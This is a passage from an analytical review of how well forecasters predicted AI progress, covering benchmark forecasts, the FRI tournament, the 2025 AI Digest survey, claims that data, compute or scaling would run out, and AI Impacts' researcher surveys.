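In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. He and his research group had spent an hour on them. MATH scores had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and at that rate the record would have reached 85%. Other benchmarks had usually slowed down after a huge first jump, so he guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. He also listed improvements that researchers had not yet tried on MATH and estimated how much each might add.

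The record reached 69.6%. Hypermind's forecasters had a median of 64.1% in July 2022, about five points too low, and the crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, had 74%, about five points too high. On MMLU, Hypermind's median was 72.5%, but GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far above anything Hypermind's forecasters thought likely. Part of that error was avoidable. The best model on MMLU at the time of the forecast, Chinchilla, scored 67.5%, but Minerva did much better than Chinchilla on the scientific subjects. Steinhardt calculated that a model with the strengths of both would score 74.2%, which was more than Hypermind's forecasters expected a year later.

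Steinhardt found that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better. He was judging himself on only two questions, but he had written down his reasoning, so he could check that as well. Most of the improvements he had listed happened, but he had forgotten that developers train newer models on more data as well as making them bigger, and that a new model can be worse in some respects than the one before.

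The MATH record also depended on the rules. The paper that set it described a method of choosing among a model's answers that raised the score by about ten points, but the method had used training data that the rules excluded. Soon after the deadline, GPT-4 scored 84.3% using a tool that runs code. Readers of Steinhardt's results disagreed about whether that should count, since many mathematics competitions ban calculators.

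### Measures other than benchmarks

In 2019 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament from Metaculus. Its 111 questions covered benchmarks, computing power, the number of research papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed how well the crowd had predicted them, though he notes that nobody else had checked his work thoroughly.

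To look for bias, Prieto recorded the percentile of the crowd's distribution at which each result fell. If the crowd is unbiased and calibrated, the results should be spread evenly over the percentiles, and for the 69 questions together they were. But two opposite errors had cancelled out. Benchmark scores rose faster than the crowd expected, while computing power and the number of papers rose more slowly. The economic indicators were also a little lower than expected, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

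These results are consistent with AI doing surprisingly well in tests and having less effect than expected outside them, but Prieto has several doubts about that interpretation. Some of the computing questions were about the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, which scientists mostly use for numerical simulations. Some of the fastest don't have the graphics chips on which developers train AI. The number of papers that appear in six months may depend mainly on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also came due before ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared or very soon afterwards, so they could hardly reflect the effects of either.

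The crowd wasn't very accurate overall. Metaculus gives a forecast a score above zero if it beats one that spreads the probability evenly over the whole range. About 70% of the forecasts in this tournament scored above zero, but their average score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all the site's questions about quantities. When the crowd expected too much progress, the result was more likely to fall below the forecast's 10th percentile than between its 10th and 50th. That is a sign of overconfidence, because most overestimates should be modest.

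A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, which Prieto cites, found weak, inconclusive evidence of the opposite bias, that forecasters had expected too much progress. In a discussion of *Personal forecasting retrospective*, one commenter uses a similar finding to argue against drawing strong conclusions from MATH and MMLU, but grants that those two benchmarks matter more than the average Metaculus question.

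### Experts against superforecasters

Hypermind and Metaculus mostly tested crowds of volunteers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, wanted to compare superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, with subject experts. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 participants answered questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Roughly half were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in those subjects.

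Participants first made forecasts alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then discussed their forecasts, first in separate groups of superforecasters and experts and later in mixed groups. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The prizes rewarded accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they also rewarded written arguments that improved other people's forecasts.

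By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. QuALITY, one of the benchmarks, tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
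|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. In the first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, although Minerva had already scored 50%. Steinhardt thinks they had missed the Minerva result, perhaps because some of them ran out of time, and that this made their forecasts far too low. One participant cited Steinhardt's own contest as a warning against underestimating progress. The superforecasters raised their forecasts in later rounds, but their final probabilities were still low.

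Over all 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. One reason for the small gap is that experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million.

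As individuals, the specialists in both groups did no better than two simple methods, assuming no change and continuing the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that these methods do well on questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and many of the 38 questions were of these kinds. Assuming no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH. The median of the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than one person's forecast, by about one standard deviation.

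The discussions did not always make forecasts better informed. Both groups ended up predicting that the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost about $100–180 million. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence article who looked up the details notes that experts had started much higher and came down after talking to others. Those who argued for low figures said that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for a few years, and that cheaper computing and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. The 2030 question is still open, but Cotra expected a run costing more than $1 billion by 2025.

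FRI had also hoped to learn whose views on long-term risks to humanity to trust. It found no clear link between how accurate people were on the 38 questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was by 2100. The four AI results are too few to settle whose views to trust, especially since all four depended on the same surge in language models' abilities.

### Forecasts for 2025

The forecasts for 2025 were more accurate. The website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people did. Epoch AI reviewed the answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. About three quarters of the forecasters said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. The forecasters were also unusually confident about AI's future, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more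 cheaply than human workers.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
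| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Cybench was the clear failure, with a median forecast 20 points too low. Epoch AI found two likely causes in the explanations a few dozen forecasters had written. Some had reasoned from how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating from the trend. Others expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions would attract unwelcome scrutiny, but the companies were more open than they expected.

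The forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score by seven points. They argued that its tasks suited the new reasoning models, that companies worked hard to do well on it, and that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start rising steeply. Epoch AI thinks these were good arguments and is puzzled that scores stopped near 81%. It doubts that faulty problems explain this, since it estimates that 5–10% of them have errors, and 87% had been solved by at least one model in its own runs. Models may still be unable to solve some of the problems, or the gap may be due to chance, so Epoch AI doesn't think forecasters as a group should change their views much because of it.

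The median forecast for FrontierMath was accurate, but it combined early forecasts that were mostly too low with later ones that were mostly too high. While the survey was running, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median among people who answered before this news was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% too high. The first group saw a best score near zero, as Hypermind's forecasters had with MATH, and the second gave too much weight to a single jump. OpenAI had also measured the 24% itself, whereas the final result was based on Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%.

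Two of the other results are less exact than they look. The RE-Bench score comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks, and stronger, untested models might have done better. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are hard to compare. Forecasters who predicted low scores on OSWorld thought it would require a good understanding of images, which language models lacked. Epoch AI says that a model can do much of the benchmark without looking at the screen, though few people knew this at the time.

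The survey also let people give 80% intervals, and between 111 and 149 people did so on each question. Across the five benchmarks, about 81% of these intervals contained the result, very close to the 80% expected. The share ranged from 70% for Cybench to 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

### Results outside the tests

Forecasters did worse on the survey's questions about money, danger and public opinion. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% intervals contained it. The survey had given an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times from the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion. Epoch AI calculates that even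 tripling from that figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters in the survey also predicted whether OpenAI would raise the danger levels it assigns to its models. Their median probability of a rise was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, but three related questions are far too few to judge forecasters' accuracy. On weapons, many forecasters had argued that models would not invent truly new threats. OpenAI's definition also covered meaningful help to people with only basic training, and forecasters underestimated how soon models would provide it.

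Forecasters overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the actual figure was about 0.6%. Some who forecast much higher figures had expected job losses to alarm people.

### Do forecasters always underestimate?

Forecasts of benchmark scores tended to be too low, but not always. Four of the five median forecasts for 2025 were too low, two of them only slightly. However, Hypermind's forecasters overestimated the robustness score in 2022, the Metaculus crowd overestimated the MATH score in 2023, and AI Digest's forecasters overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score in 2025.

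Even the weaker version, that forecasts come out too low, would not have helped a forecaster much in 2025. Suppose she had learned this from MATH and MMLU and added ten points to each median except the one for RE-Bench, which uses a different scale. Her forecasts would have been closer for Cybench and OSWorld but further off for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath. The average miss would have fallen only from 10.1 points to 9.8.

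That doesn't prove that forecasters in general learned from the surprises of 2022, because different people made the forecasts for 2025, and they came from an audience that expected very fast progress. More cautious people might have underestimated the results by as much as the superforecasters did on the olympiad. Within the survey, though, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than the rest but were no more accurate, and if anything slightly less so.

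Forecast errors seem to depend more on a benchmark's starting score than on any general bias. The worst misses on MATH and the early forecasts for FrontierMath came when scores were still in single digits and forecasters had almost no trend to extend. Cybench is a partial exception, since it started at 35% and some forecasters ignored the trend.

The pattern in Prieto's data, where tests went better than expected and other measures went worse, doesn't hold for 2025 either. Epoch AI cites a remark by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models become more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but more useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. Revenue is one of the few measures of usefulness in any of these contests, and even a group of optimists predicted only about half the actual amount. Revenue is an imperfect measure because a company can pay for an AI system before knowing whether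 it helps, but such a large underestimate is hard to explain if forecasters see progress in tests and overlook obstacles to deployment.

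## Predictions that data, computing power or the method would run out

Forecasters in the contests predicted how high a score would be on a given date. Others have predicted that progress would slow or stop because developers would run out of training text, chips and electricity, or gains from the method itself. Few of them named a date or a number, so their predictions are hard to score. Their predictions are also easy to judge too harshly, because a limit can be real even if developers find a way around it.

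All these predictions concern scaling. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2020 that a model's errors at this task fell along a smooth curve as they increased its size, the amount of text and the computing power. Companies have been scaling up all three ever since.

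### How long the text would last

The best-known forecast about text is Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022). It predicted that developers would use up high-quality text, such as books, news and scientific papers, before 2026, and lower-quality text between 2030 and 2050. A 2024 revision gave a single forecast for all public human-written text, with a median of 2028 and a range from 2026 to 2032.

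The revision compares the supply of text with the demand for it, measuring both in tokens, the fragments of text that models read. A token is about 0.8 of an English word. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that Google's index covers about 250 billion web pages, that an average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and that a token takes about four bytes. Together, these figures give a supply of roughly 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they estimated a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

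Developers can't use all of that, because much of the web is repetitive or badly written. The revision assumes that 10–40% of the text is worth training on after duplicates are removed. But developers can train a model on the same text several times, which is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. If a fifth of the text is usable and repetition multiplies its value by four, the effective supply is about 400 trillion tokens.

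The largest training sets with published sizes had 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and training sets had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, a set of 15 trillion tokens would grow to 400 trillion in three and three-quarter years, around the beginning of 2028.

Villalobos and colleagues combined this trend with a second projection, based on how much computing power developers would have. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each token and each parameter, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. The most efficient mix is about 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on D tokens should therefore have D/20 parameters, and training it takes C = 6 × D × D/20 operations, which gives:

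D = √(20C/6)

With a hundred times as much computing power, a developer needs only ten times as much text. A projection of text use based on this ratio closely matches the historical trend until about 2030 and then grows more slowly.

Demand for training text grows so fast that even a large error in the estimated supply changes the predicted date of a shortage very little. If the web held ten times as much usable text, it would last only about two and a half years longer. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that adding private messages and closed social media would delay the shortage by about a year and a half, and they doubt that companies could lawfully use most of that text.

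The 2022 forecast's first date for running out of text was wrong because it assumed that developers would need mainly edited text. Villalobos and colleagues had estimated the supply of such high-quality text at roughly ten trillion words. Training sets did reach that size on time, as Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, in 2024. But by then other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could produce better models than curated collections, so the supply of edited text was no longer the limit.

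The limit behind the 2028 date looks real, since people write a limited amount of text. It is too early to judge the prediction, and outsiders can't track it closely because the leading American companies no longer publish the sizes of their training sets. In April 2025, the Chinese company Alibaba said it had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens. That was 2.4 times as many as were used for Llama 3 a year earlier, which matches the trend exactly, but Alibaba's own models generated some of the text.

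### Text written by models

Villalobos and colleagues thought developers would probably find other sources of data when the text ran out, and did not predict that progress would end then. They also cited an estimate by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt scaling.

Paying people to write more text is too expensive to be practical. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Models write far more cheaply, and OpenAI's were reportedly producing 100 billion words a day by early 2024, or about 36 trillion a year.

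In 2024 it was unclear whether such synthetic data would help. When researchers repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier ones, the models' text became more uniform and less realistic, though mixing in human writing reduced the problem. Synthetic data worked best where a computer could check it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, for example, had learned chess and Go by playing against itself, which worked because the rules of each game determine who has won. Nobody knew whether a similar method would work for ordinary language.

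### Claims that scaling had stalled

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of deep learning, published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in *Nautilus* in March 2022. He pointed out that the scaling curves were observed patterns that might stop holding at any time, and that they measured how well a model predicts words, not how well it understands them. He wrote that bigger models had become more fluent but no more trustworthy, and he wanted researchers to combine neural networks with systems that manipulate explicit symbols and rules.

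Marcus gave no date or score, but his prediction was a poor guide to the following year's progress in AI. Minerva's jump on MATH came less than four months later, and GPT-4 came out the next March.

In November 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next big model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. In a talk that December he said pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet. He named agents, synthetic data and more computation when a model answers as possible successors. His forecast was about pretraining, although people often repeated it as a forecast about AI in general.

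OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The scores in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* largely support the reports. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions scores about 105, GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-4.5 scores 137. The gain was about 21 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 11 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, though the score for GPT-3 is very uncertain. GPT-4.5 also scored five points below o1, which OpenAI had built by a different method and released two months earlier.

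The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 set off another round of these claims. After more than two years of anticipation, many users found it only slightly better than the models they already had, and Marcus called it overhyped and underwhelming. Part of the disappointment came from a temporary fault. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the component that chooses between faster and more thorough versions of the model had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 look much less capable than it was.

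A better reason for disappointment was that GPT-5 scored only three ECI points more than o3, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But it was 24 points ahead of GPT-4, slightly more than GPT-4's lead over a version of GPT-3. Users had already received most of that improvement through models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-5 was a weak test of pretraining in any case because, by Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI used less computing power to train it than to train GPT-4.5.

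### Learning from problems with checkable answers

OpenAI trained o1 with a different method, reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and a program rewards it for correct answers. OpenAI disclosed few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own training method in January 2025.

In DeepSeek's version, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem. Suppose it gets four out of 16 attempts at a mathematics problem right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. DeepSeek subtracts this average from each reward, which gives scores of 0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones, and then adjusts the scores for how much the rewards vary. Training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the attempts with positive scores, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others. If all 16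 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reinforcement learning therefore has to start with a model that sometimes succeeds, which pretraining provides.

DeepSeek applied this to a pretrained model without showing it any solutions written by humans. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. The model also began to write much longer reasoning before answering, because long reasoning led to correct answers more often. When DeepSeek generated 64 answers to each question and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%.

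These results show that developers can improve a model without more human text by using more computing power for reinforcement learning or for producing each answer. The reinforcement learning needs problems whose answers a program can check, but developers can collect or generate a great many of those in mathematics and programming. The shortage of text that Sutskever described remained, but developers found other ways to improve models, partly by using a method he had listed.

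### What the index shows

If progress had levelled off when people said it had, the best ECI score should have risen little in the following year.

| Claim | Best score at about that time | Best score about a year later |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus's article, March 2022 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 125.8 (GPT-4) |
| Reports about Orion, November 2024 | 136.6 (o1-mini) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Reception of GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |

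Progress was slowest between the first two claims. By Epoch AI's figures, GPT-4 set a record score of 126.2 in March 2023, and almost a year later Claude 3 Opus had raised it by only 0.3 points. "Plateau" was an accurate description of the record, though rivals spent much of the year catching up with OpenAI. Since September 2024, when the first versions of o1 appeared, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, but the best score among models that do not reason at length before answering rose by only 6 points a year.

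*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, April 2026) tested whether AI progress had really changed pace. Epoch AI fitted eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, to each of four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. It fitted the curves to earlier results and measured how well they predicted later ones, mainly over the next six months. This guards against choosing a complicated curve just because it fits past results closely.

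On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best, with no sign of acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers train their models. However, its results cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

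Epoch AI can't say exactly what caused the acceleration, because developers increased reinforcement learning and computation per answer in the same few months. The starting date is also uncertain. Epoch AI had earlier placed the ECI's change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1, and the change in METR's time horizons in October. Todd's spring 2026 review, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calls it ironic that the faster trend began while people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall. The faster trend is compatible with that claim if pretraining was slowing and a newer method more than made up for it.

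The record score has continued to rise. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, 16 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. These scores are strong evidence against a general plateau in what benchmarks measure, but weaker evidence about anything else because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, developers can train models specifically to do well on benchmarks.

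### What LeCun and Marcus still have right

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that pursues a different approach. He believes that language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines need to learn how the physical world works, largely by watching it. One of his arguments is that each token may be wrong, so a long answer is almost certain to go wrong. As with the hundred-step task, this argument doesn't account for models' ability to correct their mistakes.

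LeCun's argument about data is stronger. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second. That comes to roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. A person would need hundreds of thousands of years to read that text, yet in four years the child learns to pour water and clear a table, which is still hard for robots. The comparison shows how much information people get through sight, which text barely covers. It doesn't show that language models can't learn such things, and bytes of video are far more repetitive than bytes of text.

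Marcus still argues that language models are unreliable in unfamiliar situations, and that the best systems work partly because developers connect them to tools that follow explicit rules, such as code interpreters. He sees this as support for the combination of neural networks and explicit rules that he recommended in 2022. A model that writes and runs its own program does combine the two, but most of the recent gains also needed the large neural networks that he thought had reached their limit.

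The best argument left to both men is close to Toner's, that reinforcement learning has improved models most on tasks where a computer can mark the answer. Epoch AI raises the same doubt about its own study, because the three measures that accelerated cover mostly mathematics and programming. A later result also supports the argument. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores of all. Part of the reason may be that models can't learn on the job as a new colleague would. The ECI would not detect a limit of this kind, so it can't be used to rule one out.

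### Power, chips and time

In 2024, the computation used in the largest AI training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published that year, considered four constraints that might stop this growth and estimated the largest run, in arithmetic operations, that each would allow by the end of the decade. Training GPT-4 had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

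| Possible limit | Largest training run by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Electric power, with data centres across the US working together | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency is the delay that remains no matter how many chips a company buys. A model processes each batch of data through a long series of steps, and it must finish one batch before it can learn from the next. Larger batches let more chips work at once, but beyond a certain size, enlarging a batch adds little to what the model learns from it.

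Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible in 2030, and that power would run short first. Its estimate of the power needed starts from Meta's Llama 3.1, which used 27 megawatts for 16,000 chips, at 1,700 watts each including cooling and other equipment. The 2030 run would be 5,000 times as large, but Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's, or around 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together were using about 20 gigawatts on average at the time.

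So far the construction of data centres has kept up. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, the largest AI supercomputer in September 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts. A year later Epoch AI put its successor, Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts. Reaching 6 gigawatts by 2030 would take a sixfold increase in about four years, which is slower than the recent pace.

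Very large sites take longer to build, however. xAI built Colossus in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical for such a cluster. Meta's Hyperion, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. Epoch AI expected longer construction times to slow scaling, but there was little sign of that by June 2026. The computing capacity of the largest data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

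The forecast for chips may have been too cautious. Epoch AI's central estimate was that developers could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s, Nvidia's leading chip in 2024, to training. In the third quarter of 2026 one supplier, Broadcom, shipped the equivalent of 2 million, by Epoch AI's count. If its shipments grew 2.5-fold a year, as the whole market's have since 2024, Broadcom alone would have shipped a total of 100 million before the end of 2029, though most of those chips would not go to training.

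Growth of 2.5 times a year in total AI computing power is less than the fourfold growth that training runs need. Runs can keep quadrupling for a while if they last longer or if the leading laboratories take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If their use quadrupled every year while the total grew 2.5 times, they would be using all of it in about three years. The 2030 forecast is therefore on course at the end of 2026, but fourfold growth looks harder to sustain late in the decade than it was earlier.

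### The shortage of 2026

Companies are already short of computing power, mainly because so many people want to use the models. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimated in 2025 that training, experiments and inference (running finished models) each used about a third of AI's electricity. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them.

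Rental prices also point to a shortage of computing power. The price of renting a given amount has usually fallen by about 30% a year as chips improved, but it rose by 30% in four months in early 2026, by Todd's figures. The shortage extends to the companies that make the parts. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?*. AI chips also need special high-speed memory, and the Korean manufacturer SK Hynix said in October 2025 that it had already sold all the memory it would make in 2026.

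This limit still applies, but it works differently from the ones Marcus and Sutskever described. Developers can still build better models, but the limit makes those models more expensive and forces companies to ration them, so it delays deployment more than it delays progress in tests. Using hardware more efficiently helps somewhat. Epoch AI calculates that the capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, compared with 2.6 for raw computing power.

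### Do better answers cost too much?

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, thinks rising costs will limit the new method. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* he found moderate evidence that the longest tasks are becoming more expensive for AI, even per hour of human work replaced. If he is right, part of the progress in tests comes from spending more than most customers would pay.

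However, the price of a given level of ability has fallen very fast. In December 2024 a test version of o3 scored 88% on the ARC-AGI puzzles at an estimated $4,500 per puzzle. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark. Todd estimates that Anthropic's agents can do an hour's coding work for $0.30, compared with the $30 a person would charge. These figures are compatible with Ord's, because a hard task can be very expensive when AI first attempts it and much cheaper a year later.

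Ord's argument about training is harder to answer. His October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* examined charts that OpenAI had published with o1. In those charts, raising the score on a mathematics test from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computation per answer. Ord estimated that the same gain through reinforcement learning would take about 10,000 times as much training.

Such increases were easy at first because reinforcement learning used a tiny part of the total computing power. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units and reinforcement learning uses 1. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 101 to 110, or by 9%. Once reinforcement learning also uses 100 units, another tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100. The acceleration since 2024 could therefore come partly from a period of growth that needed little extra computing power and that developers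 can't repeat.

The ECI showed no slowdown up to September 2026, about two years into that period. Developers may have found more efficient ways to train, or AI may be speeding up their research. They may also still have some room to scale up at low cost. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply, because the leading companies don't publish how they divide their computing power between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

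## Surveys of AI researchers and a standing expert panel

Two projects have asked large groups of researchers when AI will match people at their work. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors of AI papers four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and sends its members new questions about once a month. Most of the dates these groups give are decades away, but we can compare their revisions with what happened between surveys, and events have already settled or overtaken some of their nearer forecasts.

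### Four surveys since 2016

AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when machines will be able to take over every occupation. For each question, it reports the year by which the combined answers give a 50% chance. The numbers of respondents below come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and most of the dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey.

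| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | about 2140 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In 2016 researchers expected machines to be able to do every task in 45 years, around 2061, but by the end of 2024 they expected this in 18 years, around 2042. By the summer of 2022 the expected date had moved only two years earlier, even though DeepMind's programs had mastered Go and predicted the shapes of proteins, and OpenAI had published GPT-3. It moved 12 years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after that.

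The timing suggests that researchers were responding to results, particularly those they could try for themselves. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that its questions were nearly identical to the earlier ones, so the questions can't explain the change. But AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six conferences and journals in 2023, so some of the shift may be due to surveying different people.

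The latest survey has its own weaknesses. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, about 10%, of which 1,580 were usable. It thinks researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it sampled from. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, so respondents gave them before AI reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025.

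The dates also depend on the analysis. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. AI Impacts draws a curve through each person's three points, then merges the curves into one. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that both steps call for judgement. If one researcher is nearly certain of 2035 and another is nearly certain of 2095, the average of their dates is 2065. It is just as reasonable to average their probabilities, but then the chance reaches 50% soon after 2035 and stays there for sixty years.

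### Why jobs get a later date than tasks

In the latest survey, the forecast date for machines doing every occupation better and more cheaply than people is 56 years later than the date for every task. That makes little sense, because occupations consist of tasks, and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation.

An obvious explanation is that employers and lawmakers would take decades to let machines do the jobs. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, describe the question about occupations in this way, as one that requires economic deployment as well as ability. But the survey's wording rules this out. Both questions tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore jobs such as jury service where being human is the point. (Sarma and colleagues disclose that language models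 did most of the drafting of their report.)

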